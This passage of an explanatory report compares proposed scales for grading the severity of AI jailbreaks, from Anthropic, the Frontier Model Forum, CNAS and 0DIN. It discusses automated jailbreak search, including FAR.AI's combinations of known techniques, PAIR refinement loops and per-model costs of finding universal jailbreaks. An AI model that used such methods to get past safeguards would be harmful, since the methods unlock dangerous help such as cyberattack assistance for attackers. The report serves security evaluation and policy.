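The sum sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, when a narrow jailbreak produces one very dangerous output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, when a developer cannot fix the problem quickly, or when several jailbreaks are worse in combination. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

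Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large. If someone jailbreaks a model into doing the same thing today, the gain is zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

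Because the scores are added up, a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. Suppose, for simplicity, that every axis ran from 0 to 4. A prompt that gives slight help (1) on almost any task (4), takes no effort to use (4) and is public (4) would total 13. A secret technique that gives expert-level help (4) on a few tasks (1), takes skill to use (1) and is known to only one group (0) would total 6. If that group worked for a hostile state, the secret technique could easily be more dangerous. Reviewers could raise its level, but they would be relying on the kind of judgment that the scale is supposed to make more consistent.

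### Grading the Amazon report

The published criteria are detailed enough to grade the Amazon report roughly, though this grading is an interpretation and not an official score. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right and complete, the capability gain is zero. Scoring ends at that point, so the jailbreak, which led to the first recall of its kind, would rate CJS-0.

If a tester showed that the same technique could also find vulnerabilities that weaker models miss, its capability gain would be positive and the other axes would count. Breadth would probably be above zero, because the technique worked on more than one vulnerability. Discoverability would be low if Amazon, Anthropic and the government kept the technique to themselves, but high if it were simple enough for others to find by chance. The jailbreak would then rate above informational, but probably well below critical.

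The grade therefore depends almost entirely on one measurement by Anthropic, the model's developer. Anthropic also wrote the rule that makes this measurement decisive, shortly after a dispute in which the rule would have favoured the company. Amazon helped draft the scale, which is some reassurance because its researchers had made the report, but Amazon also sells access to Claude through its cloud service.

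The rule is still defensible, because without it a technique that makes a model recite a textbook could rate as severe just for being easy and well known. But a zero should mean that testers looked for a capability gain and found none, and the draft does not require them to try the technique on harder tasks before giving a zero. It is also unclear whether reviewers may raise a level once a zero has ended the scoring.

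### When software does the retrying

In the outline of 30 June, Anthropic said that a jailbreak would score low on ease of weaponization if it needed "a great deal of skilled prompting and many retries", and high if it worked on the first or second attempt. This makes sense for a person typing into a chat window, but in a refinement loop neither requirement takes much human effort. Under the outline, a jailbreak that needs 90 attempts would score low even if a program could make all 90 in a few minutes.

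A FAR.AI test after Fable 5's return shows how cheap automated searching for jailbreaks can be. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the researchers had software combine more than 60 publicly documented techniques. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, such as biology or cybersecurity.

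| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert-guided combinations | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, about one random combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak. About three quarters of the expert-guided combinations worked, but an attacker without an expert could make up for it with more attempts. None of the 1,500 attempts on Fable 5 succeeded, which is good evidence that this kind of search rarely works on it. The true success rate could still be as high as about one in 500, assuming the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. A more capable attacker model might also do better than combinations of known techniques. AI Frontiers refers to a later jailbreak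 that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Anthropic's July draft improves on the outline by separating finding a technique from using it. Ease of weaponization now starts once the attacker has what the company calls the "recipe", and discoverability covers how hard the recipe is to get. A universal jailbreak that took a program 10,000 attempts to find, but then works at once on any request, would now score high for ease of weaponization, and the attempts would count only towards discoverability. The draft also measures weaponization by human effort and skill, so it no longer has an explicit penalty for retries that software can make.

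The separation is incomplete, though. In its summary of the axes, Anthropic describes ease of weaponization as including whether "reproducing or finding the technique" takes advanced skill with language models. A reviewer following this description would count the difficulty of finding a jailbreak twice and give a lower grade to one that is hard to find but trivial to use.

The discoverability score also assumes that humans do the searching. A jailbreak that takes a specialist months to find scores zero, but the draft does not specify how to score one that would take a specialist months and a program one night. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret can also score zero. That is reasonable if others are unlikely to find it, but someone else could run the same automated search and get the same result. The UK AI Security Institute's attack method has been public since February 2026,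 and CNAS argues that it has made jailbreaks easier to find.

With refinement loops, it is also unclear what to grade. PAIR writes a new prompt for every harmful request. A reviewer who graded one of these prompts would give it a breadth of zero, because it unlocked only one thing, and a low discoverability, because nobody else had it. PAIR itself, graded as the technique, might score high on both, because an attacker can use it for any request and its method is public. The two grades could be several levels apart even though the real-world harm is the same. A simple remedy would be to grade the easiest known way of producing the harmful output, including any software that the attacker can download.

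Capability gain has a similar weakness. Anthropic lowers the score if a jailbreak produces many wrong answers and an expert has to pick out the right ones. In cybersecurity, a program can often do the sorting by running each exploit against a test copy of the software and keeping those that work. A low rate of correct answers then means the attacker needs more attempts, but not an expert.

### Other scales

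The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks across companies. Kumari, in *Explained*, reported the release of its first version, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes how it works. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

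It scores four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up the severity of a jailbreak, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. A capability gain of 3 means that the jailbroken model performs about as well in cyberattacks as one without safeguards. A scope of 3 requires success in at least two unrelated kinds of offensive work. As in Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with no capability gain cannot rate as serious. The Forum adds that such a jailbreak may still be harmful, and that developers should deal with it through their ordinary policies.

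The Forum's treatment of automation is clearer than Anthropic's. Its score for ease of deployment depends on how much a person must steer the attack, from 0 if it needs an expert throughout to 3 if a novice can start it and let it run. Ease of discovery reflects money as well as skill, and a jailbreak scores 0 if finding it takes heavy spending on computing, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. An expensive automated search therefore lowers the discovery score without affecting the deployment score. FAR.AI's figures show that testers can measure such costs, but the figures will need frequent updating as attacker models become cheaper and better.

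CNAS suggested its own four axes in June. Two of them, universality and the danger of the unlocked content, are close to Anthropic's first two. Diffusion is the number of people who can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who reads a published prompt. Depth, which has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft, distinguishes jailbreaks that work for one message from those that last through a conversation or a long agentic task. Depth would have captured the Institute's progress on Fable 5 from a single turn to multi-step work.

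Bug bounty operators need a scale too. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 · BV + 0.15 · BM + 0.3 · RT + 0.3 · FD).

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique affects, and BM is the share of tested models. The other two terms reflect how well the technique adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the output is. A technique that works on only one vendor in five and one model in ten gets 0.65 of a possible 4 points from BV and BM, so it can score at most 6.65, however dangerous that one model is.

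0DIN's formula has no term for capability gain, so 0DIN and Anthropic could rank the same two jailbreaks in opposite orders. A technique that draws well-known attack methods out of every company's models would score high on 0DIN's scale but only CJS-0 on Anthropic's. That is sensible for 0DIN, which wants to know how many products a technique affects, but its score would be a poor guide for a government deciding whether to suspend a model.

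| Scale | If the output is available elsewhere | Difficulty of finding the jailbreak | Difficulty of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CJS draft | Scoring ends at zero | Specialist effort and secrecy | Human effort and skill |
| Frontier Model Forum, as Tom's Hardware describes it | Limits the whole rating | Spending, access and infrastructure | Human steering or automation |
| CNAS | Lowers one axis of four | Number of people able to obtain or reproduce it | No separate axis |
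| 0DIN | No effect | No term | No term |

### Whose models set the baseline?

Measuring capability gain requires deciding what attackers already have. Anthropic's draft lists scanners, public exploit frameworks and comparable resources, and its Log4Shell example shows this baseline rising as tools improve. The Forum also counts black-market services and models with fewer safeguards. Tom's Hardware describes a jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic to knock it offline. Criminals already sell such attacks, so the jailbreak adds little unless the model does it better.

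Neither approach fully settles how to treat a rival model with weak safeguards. Grok 4.5 is not freely available for cyberattacks, but finding a universal jailbreak for it cost only $58. If testers include a jailbroken Grok's abilities in the baseline, the severity rating of a jailbreak of any other company's model depends on the company with the weakest safeguards. As that company's models improve, jailbreaks of Fable 5 will rate lower, even if Fable 5 stays the same. If testers leave those abilities out, they may rate a jailbreak as severe when it saves an attacker only $58.

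Anthropic avoided this problem in June, at least for the search for vulnerabilities, by saying that other models could find them without a jailbreak. It may not be able to say the same in future cases. Anthropic argued that a breach of Fable 5 did little harm because attackers could get the same help elsewhere, while FAR.AI warns that attackers turned away by one model can move to the next. Both can be true. Suspending Fable 5 would do little to stop an attacker whose task Grok 4.5 can also perform, but Grok 4.5 would still need fixing even if the Fable 5 jailbreak were graded as low severity.
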